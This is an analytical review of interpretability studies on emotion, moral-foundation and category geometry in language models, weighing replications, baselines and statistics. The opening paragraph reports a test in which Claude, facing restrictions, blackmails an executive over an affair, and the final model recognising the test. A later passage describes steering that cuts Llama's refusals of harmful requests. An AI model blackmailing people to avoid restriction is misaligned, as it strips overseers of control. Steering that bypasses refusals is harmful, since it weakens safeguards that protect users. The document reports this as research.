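The more alarming results come from a test in which Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to face restrictions and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude blackmail the executive more often, and adding "calm" made it do so much less often. These effects appeared at strengths of 0.1 or less, well below the strength at which the model lost track of the activities above. Under the strongest steering away from "calm", it often told the whole company about the affair instead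 of blackmailing the executive. The team used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

In one failed experiment, the researchers looked for a direction that represents a character's emotion all the time, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues covering 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, a problem that held-out dialogues from the same generator had not exposed.

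### The same analysis on open models

Hollowell replicated the study on Gemma 2 27B and found both axes about as clearly as Anthropic had. Van der Ben and colleagues got more mixed results when they replicated it on two smaller models. Valence appeared in both models, whichever model had written the stories, but only at some layers. The table gives the first component's correlation with valence at its best layer and at two-thirds of the way through the model, where Anthropic took its vectors. The last column gives the second component's correlation with arousal, also at two-thirds depth.

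| Model | Stories by | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A team that had preregistered Anthropic's choice of layer would have reported that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence axis, while one that picked the best layer would have reported a closer match than Anthropic's. The match at layer 16 is real, because a search over 40 layers cannot produce a correlation of 0.83 by luck with around 170 words. But the table undermines the idea that a rule about depth carries over from one model to another.

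The correlation in Gemma also fell suddenly, from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 on Gemma's own stories. The model is unlikely to have lost the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in a single layer. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of the vectors across layers using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotation and equals 1 for identical arrangements. In Gemma it was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers. A plausible explanation is that another component came to account for more variance than valence, which moved valence from the first component to the second or third. Correlating the ratings with the next few components would test this.

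The valence axis was also unstable. For each layer, the team found the direction that best matched human valence ratings, then compared these directions across layers. In Apertus, on its own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' directions never exceeded 0.49, even though the overall arrangement hardly changed over the last ten layers. The team suggests that the directions may be mostly noise. That would be likely with only nine stories per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200. Whatever the cause, a valence direction from one layer of this model would be a doubtful choice for steering at another.

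Arousal replicated worst. Apertus's arousal correlation on its own stories was highest at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, which would explain why both models did better on them. If so, Anthropic's arousal correlation of 0.66 depends partly on how Claude writes.

These failures are limited evidence. Anthropic did not release its code, so the replication had to reconstruct the method from the paper's description. The replication also did not test steering, so the causal findings remain unchecked in these two models.

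### Letting the ratings shape the map

Human labels and ratings can influence an emotion map at several stages, and the more they can shape it, the less a match with them means. The Procrustes test by Choi and Weber limits this influence because it can only rotate, reflect and rescale a finished map. The fit was significant at most layers of Gemma-2-9B, about half the layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Chance alone would give about four significant layers in the Llama model.

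The data behind the map are less neutral than the test, because the study kept only comments that the model had labelled correctly. In another experiment in the study, Choi and Weber took pairs of emotions that Gemma confused and measured how far each comment's activations lay from the boundary between the two. Misclassified comments lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and there were more than twice as many of them (8,748 against 3,858). The study therefore built the map from the clear cases and set aside the comments that sit between categories. This need not change where the category averages lie, but it makes the categories look more distinct than they are.

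The study also dropped two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, because they labelled too few comments correctly. Its result therefore applies to models that are reasonably good at naming emotions in human terms. This filter might well have excluded models that organise emotions differently.

Choi and Weber also analysed brain recordings from 123 people who had watched emotional video clips, and found the same V shape as in the language models. They again based the distances on classifier accuracy, so the parallel is less striking because the method could have produced the V in both cases.

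The team tested a prediction based on the V. If emotions lie along a curve with neutral at its lowest point, then pushing the activations straight from joy to anger would take them through a region they never normally occupy, and the text should become incoherent. Going through neutral should help. The researchers steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct while it wrote single sentences, and three people rated 80 of these on scales from 1 to 10 without knowing how they had been made. Steering strongly affected valence, which averaged 7.3 for sentences steered towards joy and 1.1 for those steered towards anger. The angry sentences were also barely coherent, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. Going through neutral did not help, as coherence was 2.4, compared with 2.5 for the direct route. But this may not be a fair test of the curve. Steering adds vectors, and adding two of them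 at the same layer has the same effect as adding their sum, so the activations may never have followed the curve.

Sun and colleagues let ratings shape their axes much more, fitting them to each model's own ratings of 27 emotion labels. They report no test on held-out labels. Their only check on new items was to project English words onto the axes, and Llama's valence axis did well on this check while its arousal axis did poorly.

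The problem with arousal comes partly from the list of emotion labels. Llama rated the 27 labels from −1 (very calm) to +1 (very activated), and only sadness and disappointment scored below zero. The list has no "calm", "serene" or "bored". The calm end of the fitted axis therefore depends heavily on two unpleasant emotions, and the quarter of the circle for calm, pleasant feelings is almost empty. When the team replaced the model's ratings with human ones, the fit for arousal in Llama rose from 0.87 to 0.95, but the arousal axes fitted to the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The paper reports a cosine above 0.65 at every layer, so the axes could differ by up to 49 degrees, while the two valence axes never differed by more than about 26 degrees.

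The steering results support these axes better than the fit does. On a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% of the time without steering and 59.5% with a moderate push towards high arousal, while steering in random directions changed the rate by 2 or 3 percentage points. A stronger push cut refusals to 5%, but at that strength between 29% and 71% of the answers under arousal steering were no longer normal text. Arousal steering also affected refusals in two Qwen models.

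It is unclear whether the axis works as arousal. Sun and colleagues describe each emotion vector as a mixture of valence and arousal. Llama rated excitement as both very pleasant and very activated, and high arousal reduced refusals, so adding the excitement vector should reduce them too. Instead, it raised them from 86.5% to between 90% and 94%, as did the vectors for joy, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. This may be because the team computed each of the 27 emotion vectors by subtracting the average for neutral comments, so they all share a component that separates emotional from neutral text. The axes lack this component because centring removed it before the regression. If this explanation is right, emotion of any kind affects refusals in a way that neither axis captures.

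The paper attributes the effect to the few tokens, such as "I", that nearly always begin refusals. The directions that make the model produce these tokens lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the plane, so steering towards high arousal makes them less likely. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such tokens at their initial values, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. Freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. On this account, the axis changes behaviour because of where certain words lie, which is a more modest claim than that an excited model becomes more compliant.

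Labels influence a map most when the mapping method itself receives them. UMAP, for example, can take each text's emotion label along with its activations and then pull texts with the same label together. Such a map can show well how known categories relate, but the gaps between its clusters are not evidence of groups in the activations, since randomly assigned labels would also produce some separation. A fairer version would fit the map to half of the texts and then place the other half on it without their labels.

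### Emotion trees

Some evidence for a human-like hierarchy of emotions comes from models' outputs rather than their activations. In *Emergence of hierarchical emotion organization in large language models* (2025), Zhao, Okawa and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assign to emotion words as answers. According to Choi and Weber's summary, the study found hierarchies that match the psychologist Robert Plutchik's emotion wheel, and the hierarchies were more complex in larger models.

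To draw a tree from such probabilities, an analyst needs a rule for making one emotion the parent of another. The natural rule uses asymmetry in how often they occur together. Suppose a model processes 1,000 short scenes and gives "joy" a high probability for 300 of them, "optimism" for 60, and both for 48. Joy is likely in 80% of the scenes where optimism is, but optimism is likely in only 16% of the scenes where joy is. This suggests that optimism is a kind of joy, so the rule makes joy the parent if 80% exceeds a chosen threshold.

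The threshold matters because common words can look like parents by accident. If joy and optimism were unrelated, joy would still be likely in about 30% of the optimistic scenes, because it is likely in 30% of all scenes, while optimism would be likely in only 6% of the joyful ones. With a threshold of 25%, this asymmetry would make joy the parent of optimism and of every other rarer word, whatever that word meant. The analyst should therefore compare each percentage with how common the parent word is overall, and show the tree at several thresholds.

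A threshold could also affect the comparison between models. A small model that spreads its probability over many words might produce few links above the threshold, so its tree would look simpler even if it related emotions in the same way as a larger model. Setting each model's threshold so that all the trees have the same number of links would remove this difference.

The figures colour the words by human emotion group, so single-colour branches stand out and exceptions are easy to overlook. The quantitative comparison in the paper's appendix is a better basis for judging the match. A suitable null baseline would keep the shape of the tree, shuffle the emotion words among its nodes, and count how often a parent and child share a group.

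Even a tree that passes such a test describes a model's answers, not its activations. A model could classify optimism as a kind of joy even if its activations for the two form one continuous cloud. A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by clustering the activations for the same scenes, layer by layer, and checking whether the tree's branches reappear.

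## Moral foundations studies

Most of the emotion studies report that a model's activations match a human scheme. Reblitz-Richardson's study of six moral foundations reports a failed match, so it is a chance to check whether a negative result meets the standards required of a positive one.

### Readable but not clustered

The probes in Reblitz-Richardson's study identified every foundation almost perfectly, but on only 16 test texts per foundation. Even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes do pass one important baseline, a comparison with the untrained model. They were right 51% of the time on OLMo-2 1B before any training, where guessing gives 50%, and 97% of the time after 5,000 training steps.

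For the clustering test, Reblitz-Richardson ran k-means and spectral clustering, which groups items by their links to near neighbours, on OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences only. Reblitz-Richardson used the silhouette score to choose between 2 and 8 clusters, so the foundation labels did not influence the choice. The clusters' AMI with the foundations peaked at 0.032 and was close to zero at most of the 32 layers.

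Choosing k without the labels is good practice, but it can keep the AMI below 1 even when no foundation is split between clusters. If the rule chose two clusters and each held exactly three whole foundations, the AMI would be about 0.55. The observed AMI of 0.032 is far below that. The silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08, so the sentences hardly formed groups of any kind.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the clustering picked up a moral component that all the foundations share. That is doubtful, because every sentence in this test was moral, and a component they all share can't divide them unless it varies in strength. The clusters more likely reflect topic. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), k-means with k = 6 sorted embeddings of moral scenarios almost perfectly (ARI 0.976) into the six actions they described, such as stealing, euthanasia and protest. Stories about stealing share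 a subject and much of their vocabulary, whereas sentences about fairness can be about wages, exams or card games.

### Ten possible splits

Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. To test this division, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the mean cosine between the two groups from the mean cosine within them, and repeated the calculation for every other split of the six foundations into two groups of three.

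At layer 7 of the 1B model, the cosines average 0.265 within the theory's groups and 0.260 between them. Three of the ten possible splits give a larger difference, so p = 0.4. The largest difference comes from putting care, fairness and loyalty in one group and liberty, authority and sanctity in the other, a split the theory gives no reason to expect. Its cosines average 0.280 within groups and 0.250 between them.

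Across the layers, p ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 in the 1B model and from 0.30 to 0.90 in the 7B model. The lowest possible value was 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports "no evidence" of the grouping rather than concluding that it is absent, and adds that the study did not check whether the test would detect a grouping planted in the data.

The result is still a little more informative than the floor on p suggests. If the theory's two groups dominated the geometry, their split would rank first at most layers, and p would be 0.10. In the 1B model, the split never ranked above fourth. A strong grouping is therefore unlikely in these directions, but noise could easily obscure a weak one. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, the new directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the originals, so a difference of 0.005 between two averages means very little.

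### How neutral texts can create a moral axis

All the cosines between the six moral directions are positive, and in the middle and later layers of the 1B model they average about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign of a shared moral component. Before accepting that, we need to know how similar the directions would be if the concepts had nothing in common.

The answer depends on the neutral texts. Suppose the average activations for six unrelated concepts lie at right angles to one another, each at distance a from some central point, and the average for a single pool of neutral texts lies at distance b, at right angles to all six. The direction for a concept runs from the neutral average to the concept's average. Any two such directions have a dot product of b² and a squared length of a² + b², so their cosine is

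b²/(a² + b²).

If a and b are equal, the cosine is 0.5, although the concepts are unrelated. The six directions look alike because they all start from the same neutral average. If each concept has its own neutral texts, and their averages are also at right angles to all the others, the dot product and the cosine are both zero.

Reblitz-Richardson showed this effect with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. An earlier version of the study compared the moral directions only with random vectors, a comparison that could not have revealed the problem.

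| Concepts | Neutral texts | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral | matched to each concept | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | matched to each foundation | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral | one pool for all six | 0.53 |

An analyst who contrasted all six foundations with the same pool of neutral texts could thus report a strong common "moral" axis that came entirely from the pool. With matched neutral texts, the moral directions are still far more similar to each other than the non-moral directions are, so the shared pool does not explain the 0.26.

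Shared emotion is another possible explanation. Matching cancels only what the neutral texts have in common, so the moral texts could still share other features, and moral sentences are usually emotional. Only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, concerns emotion, so this set could not have been used to detect a common emotional axis. A set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral texts would settle the question. Reblitz-Richardson names this control and says that the study did not run it.

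The non-moral concepts are also unrelated to each other, whereas the six foundations are all moral concepts. Six sports or six illnesses might also have a mean cosine of 0.26. Comparing the foundations with emotional but morally neutral events, such as storms, illnesses, exam results and birthdays, would deal with both problems.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They wrote 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. People's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings were correlated (r = 0.46). On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. The sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions in the activations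 were also correlated, and reversing the moral direction made the grammar ratings more accurate.

An apparent moral direction may therefore partly represent good and bad in general. Cho and colleagues conclude from supplementary tests that emotional tone doesn't explain the link between morality and price. Their tests don't establish this for the OLMo directions, which come from other models and texts, but they suggest that the missing control should cover non-moral kinds of value as well as emotion.

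Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the analysis on 30 published vignettes written and validated by psychologists. The directions were again similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62 at one layer of the 7B model. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high figure to having only five vignettes per foundation. But this analysis contrasted all the vignettes with a shared neutral baseline, the same construction that gave 0.53 for unrelated concepts, so it adds little support for a shared moral component.

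The study also overstates its result by calling it "integration," which it defines as directions that are distinct but related, with angles that reflect known relationships from moral psychology. It found no sign of those relationships and bases its claim of integration only on the positive cosines.

### The care–sanctity pair

Reblitz-Richardson did not find the theory's groups and points instead to the pairing of care with sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers. The study attributes this pairing to their shared concern with protection and to similar "distributional signatures" in the training text.

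This reading does not meet the standard that the study applies to the theory. Reblitz-Richardson compared the theory's grouping with every other split and stated how weak that test was, but did not test the care–sanctity pair. Six foundations form 15 pairs, so even if someone had predicted this pair in advance and it had turned out to be the most similar, p would be 1/15, or 0.067. Nobody had predicted it, some pair has to come out as the most frequent, and the ten layers are not separate confirmations.

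The cosines make the explanation harder to believe. The study prints them in full for three layers:

| Layer | Care–sanctity cosine | Mean of all pairs | Rank among the 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.216 | 10th |
| 7 | 0.229 | 0.262 | 12th |
| 15 | 0.195 | 0.262 | 13th |

In all three, care and sanctity are less similar than an average pair. The three most similar pairs are always the ones formed by liberty, loyalty and authority. Once a clustering tree has joined these three, only care, fairness and sanctity remain, and two of them can end up in the same branch without being very similar. At layers 7 and 15, Ward's method joins care to fairness rather than to sanctity.

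The pairing of care and sanctity was also the most stable feature of OLMoE, a related model with a different architecture, and it persisted when the neutral texts were written and filtered differently. This makes the pairing less likely to be an accident of one dataset, but it is not evidence that protection is what the two foundations share. The study did not count how often words for care and sanctity occur together in the training text, although OLMo's training data are public. Another test would be to write sentences about loyalty that involve protecting someone and see whether their activations move towards care and sanctity.

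### Dilemmas and writing style

Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions for 15 kinds of moral dilemma, one for each pair of foundations, and these clustered apart from the directions for the six foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson projected all 21 directions onto the space that the foundation directions span, the separation disappeared. Sanctity, for example, clustered with the dilemmas that pit it against fairness or care. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the original separation came from writing style.

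The disappearance itself is weak evidence. The foundation directions lie within that space, so the projection leaves them unchanged, while the dilemma directions keep only about 11% of their squared length on average. Removing most of what distinguishes two sets usually makes them harder to separate, whatever the difference was about.

The new neighbours are more informative, because the projection did not force sanctity to join its own dilemmas. On a separate measure, an average of 9.1% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 3.9% for planes of foundations it did not involve. Both results indicate that the activations reflect which foundations a dilemma is about, although shared vocabulary could produce the same results.

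The study gives two explanations of what the discarded 89% contains. In discussing the clusters, it attributes this part to style. It then attributes the same part to features of moral conflict, such as tension and trade-offs, and the abstract states that the model "represents moral tension itself". The explanations could both be partly true, but the study's texts can't be used to tell them apart, because all the dilemmas were narratives and all the single-foundation texts were statements. Adding narratives without a conflict and conflicts written as plain statements would separate the two explanations.

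### Moral directions and Reddit posts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer match with human morality. The team used five foundations, leaving out liberty, with about 200 vignettes for each. A language model wrote most of the vignettes in the style of the psychologists' originals, and experts reviewed them. For each foundation, the team averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for a sixth set, which described breaches of social convention.

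They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They had not used these posts to build the directions, which makes this a stronger test than most in the emotion literature. For each post, they measured how far its activations lay along a direction, and checked whether, for example, posts labelled "care" scored higher on the care direction than non-moral posts did.

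The scores separated moral posts from non-moral ones, but only slightly. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen post labelled with a moral foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across seven models without instruction tuning, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.66. At the median AUC for authority, using the scores to sort equal numbers of moral and non-moral posts would give the right answer about 58% of the time.

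Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the foundations separate, because they come from the layer where each foundation separated best. At some layers the separation was reversed. In the last layers of one Llama model, posts about fairness and sanctity scored lower on their own directions than non-moral posts did. The team also kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which removed the borderline cases. Repeatedly shuffling the labels and choosing the best layer each time would show how much of the separation could come from the choice of layer alone.

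The January 2026 version of the paper, which covered two models, reported that the separation rose sharply in the final layers. But activations grow with depth, so the distances between them grow too. The current version covers 14 models and divides the distances by the scatter of the scores, which makes layers and models comparable.

The choice of baseline matters here too, because all five directions start from the same set of convention vignettes. They may therefore share an axis that separates moral from conventional breaches, or one that comes only from the shared vignettes. A care direction could separate posts about care from non-moral posts along that axis. Yu and colleagues also contrasted the foundations directly with each other to test whether a model distinguishes them, and the results varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, posts about sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard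 deviations apart, but those about loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart.

That fits badly with the first version's conclusion that the foundations are "highly separable", which it used to support theories with several distinct moral concerns. The pattern looks more like three groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority.

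The paper's explanation for this cluster has the same weakness as the protection story. The first version suggested that training on human feedback had merged the three foundations in Llama, because it rewards following instructions (authority), being helpful (loyalty) and avoiding bias (fairness). But the current version also finds loyalty and authority close together in the seven models without this training, so the training can't be the whole explanation. The Reddit posts with these two labels may resemble each other.

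Yu and colleagues also tested whether models use the directions, by adding them to the activations while a model filled in a questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction. A harder test used a direction from authority towards care and a different questionnaire, about general values. For each of six outcomes, the answers changed as theory predicts in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. This is weaker evidence than 84 independent checks would be, because outcomes within a model tend to change together. For any one outcome, flipping a coin for each model would give at least 10 correct out of 14 about 9% of the time, and at least 11 about 3% of the time.

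### Whether the studies conflict

The two studies tested different claims, so their results can both hold for the same model even though they seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues write that models distinguish moral foundations in a way that "aligns with human judgments". They used labelled vignettes to construct directions and found that these carry over weakly to labelled posts, so the categories are decodable to some extent. Reblitz-Richardson clustered without labels and reports that the clusters barely match the foundations.

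Where the studies ask the same question, they largely agree. Neither finds the theory's two groups. Yu and colleagues report that fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models. They also report that sanctity stands apart from the other foundations in 12, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Both studies find loyalty and authority close together, as the theory predicts. The evidence on care and sanctity is mixed. In the two models for which the first version printed all the distances, sanctity was far from every other foundation, with care the nearest, while in the three OLMo matrices it was nearest to authority.

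It must be possible to count a departure from the theory as a mismatch, and the discussion by Yu and colleagues makes that difficult. They note that the relations between foundations vary across human cultures, and they compare the unexpected position of fairness with findings from non-Western samples. The variation is real, and they say that their results do not directly test the theory. But if the usual grouping counts as a match, and any other grouping is accepted because it resembles one found in some other culture, then no arrangement of the five foundations could count as a mismatch.

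A larger study gives less support for a match with human judgment. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared 23 models with crowd workers' judgments of everyday actions, sorted into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations. For each category, they subtracted the overall mean from the activations of its most typical actions and averaged the results. The averages for sanctity and degradation pointed in roughly opposite directions, as one would expect of a virtue and its vice, with a mean cosine of −0.75. But the mean cosine was 0.31 for care and harm, and 0.65 for authority and subversion.

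Li and colleagues conclude that most models fail to separate virtue from vice in these two foundations. The cosines alone aren't enough to support this conclusion, because two directions with a cosine of 0.65 are 49 degrees apart, which may be enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Topic could again explain the cosines. Obeying a boss and defying one are both about bosses, whereas praying and eating something disgusting have little in common.

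Their other measures are less open to this objection. Linear probes explained at most 26% of the variance across all ten ratings, and at most 34% for care and harm, the easiest foundation to predict. Part of the shortfall must come from the ratings, because each one reflects a single annotator's opinion. In the four models where they compared similarities between pairs of actions, the correlation with human similarities was only about 0.05 to 0.06. That fits the low AMI from OLMo. The moral categories account for a small part of how these models arrange texts about everyday actions, even where a probe can find them.

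Running each method on the other study's material would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the texts. The 200 vignettes per foundation are enough to cluster without labels, and the OLMo directions, with their matched neutral texts, could be used to score the Reddit posts.

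## Studies of everyday concepts and hierarchies

Everyday categories should be easier to find in a language model than moral ones, because people rarely disagree about whether a dog is a mammal, and words for animals tend to appear in different texts from words for furniture. Studies do report closer matches for everyday categories, but a dispute over one study shows that an analysis can produce a neat hierarchy from nonsense.

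### Animals, mammals and right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how a model represents the relations among "animal", "mammal" and "dog". They studied unembedding vectors rather than activations. A model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation vector with each of these vectors, and a larger product means a higher probability.

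The probabilities stay the same if someone stretches the unembedding vectors in one direction and shrinks the activations to compensate. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which angles between unembedding vectors are the right ones, and the analyst has to choose. Park and colleagues chose whitening, which subtracts the mean vector and rescales the rest so that they vary equally in all directions:

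g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. Suppose the vectors average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these are at right angles. The reason for choosing whitening was an earlier theory, by some of the same researchers, that concepts which can vary independently, such as the sex of a person and the language of a text, should be perpendicular.

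A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely when added to the final activation, without changing the odds of "dog" against "sparrow". Park and colleagues prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector. It follows that the vector for a category is perpendicular to the difference between a subcategory and that category:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

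For example, let animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1). Subtracting animal from mammal leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the animal vector.

The theory also predicts that the vectors for a set of categories are the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish, or a tetrahedron if a fourth category is added. The researchers reported that the theory's predictions held in tests on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary.

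### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same geometry appears where it should not. They ran the original code on lists of emotion words, and joy appeared perpendicular to sadness rather than opposite to it. They also made five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each and found the same right angles and simplices. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors gave similar pictures for the animal categories.

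An example with six tokens, a to f, and vectors with six dimensions shows why. Whitening can make the six token vectors perpendicular, so they can serve as the axes: a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

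blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0),

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0),

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

The invented hierarchy satisfies the relation exactly, although the words mean nothing. (The critique adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the average has the length that the original definition requires. Six vectors also can't all be perpendicular once their mean is gone, but the product is zero either way.)

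Gemma 2B represents 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random vectors in that space are nearly perpendicular, so Golechha and colleagues expect the relation to hold approximately for almost any made-up hierarchy.

Finding that four categories form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron, is not evidence of anything. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do.

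### Park's reply

Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and described several that the team had since added.

Park first disputed the emotion result. The critics had plotted the words in the plane of "sadness" and "all emotions" without computing a vector for joy. When Park computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, so those two vectors were far from perpendicular.

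The theory doesn't predict that joy and sadness have opposite vectors. Both are emotions, so their vectors should share a component, as the vectors for mammal and bird do. A text that makes "joy" a likely next word may well make "sadness" likelier too, compared with an unrelated word such as "carburettor". But the critics' practical worry remains, because reversing such a joy vector would not be a good way to steer a model towards sadness.

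Another baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines were then far from zero, which Park correctly took as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not produce the relation. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between v and u − v is −0.71, because both vectors contain v, so unrelated vectors clearly fail the test. The bleggs pass because every lant is also a blegg.

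The most revealing baseline randomly gave each word another word's vector. The category "mammal" might then contain the vectors for "sandwich" and "running", but "animal" would contain them too, because the word lists still overlap. The right angles remained, which the published paper explains with the same algebra as the blegg example. The critics were therefore correct that right angles computed from the full word lists are not evidence that the model represents a hierarchy.

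To remove the effect of the overlap, the team estimated each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so about 30% of the words in the mammal sample were missing from the animal sample. The right angles remained with the real vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones.

The size of the change in the shuffled vectors is predictable. If the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and each category's vector is an average, the cosine becomes

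−0.3/√(r − 0.4),

where r is the number of words in the parent category divided by the number in the child. It is −0.24 when the parent is twice as large and −0.10 when it is ten times as large, which is in line with the value of about −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention. Real vectors escape this because a mammal word that is missing from the animal sample still resembles the animal words that are in it.

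### Which claims survive

The published version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, includes these baselines. The table compares the real vectors with the shuffled ones.

| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A category's vector picks out members that were not used to compute it | yes | no |
| Siblings, such as mammal and bird, are similar | yes | no |
| Parents and children, such as animal and mammal, are similar | yes | yes |
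| Right angles, using all the words | yes | yes |
| Right angles, using separate samples | yes | no |

Only the tests where the two columns differ are evidence about meaning. In their final abstract, the critics still call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the simplices and the original plots, but too strong for the other three results.

Two of those three may have a leak. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "dog" could be in the training sample and "Dogs" in the test sample. If a word has four forms and each has a 70% chance of being in the training sample, a form in the test sample has at least one of the other three in training about 97% of the time. Shuffling doesn't reveal the leak because it also destroys the resemblance between "dog" and "Dogs". A better control would keep the real vectors, group the words into nonsense categories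 with all forms of a word together, and apply the same split. If the nonsense categories also passed, the test would be measuring spelling variants rather than kinds of animal.

The best evidence is that sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, are similar even though they have few words in common. This shows that the unembedding vectors follow part of WordNet's structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this match to how often words occur together.

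The right angles depend on the analyst's choice of coordinates as well as on the vectors, so "the model encodes hierarchy as orthogonality" is too simple a description. Without whitening, the cosines are not close to zero. That doesn't make whitening wrong, because the model's behaviour does not determine which angles are correct. The method also applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an open question. They did not compare WordNet with a rival taxonomy.

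Even in the final layer, the theory holds only approximately. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. The theory predicts that this leaves the odds between mammal and reptile words unchanged. The average change in their log odds was only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds between two words by about 3.4. The team estimated the vectors using all the words, so these figures don't test the theory on new words.

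The claim about simplices has mostly become a definition. In the published abstract, Park and colleagues say that categories form polytopes, shapes with flat sides and any number of corners. They define a category's polytope as the region spanned by its members' vectors, so even {dog, sandwich, running} has one. They prove that the polytope is a simplex only when the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the set's members. The testable prediction is that the words gather at the corners, and Park describes the words as "slightly dispersed" in practice.

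### Fruit, furniture and birds

Park and colleagues specified which words belonged to each category. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues instead clustered words without labels, then compared the clusters with human categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as fruit, furniture and birds, from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. They ran k-means on vectors from more than 40 models, with k set to the number of human categories.

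The mean AMI was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, which represent each word without context. The researchers then put each word into the sentence "This is a [word]." and clustered the activations at every layer. The AMI was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The match is far above chance, but several choices affect how to interpret it.

The psychologists chose these words as examples of particular categories, so the list leaves out most words that might fall between categories. Clustering single words is also easier than clustering whole texts, which mix many subjects. The AMI of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that models represent fruit and furniture more clearly than emotions, for which Iyer and colleagues got at most 0.21 on Reddit comments.

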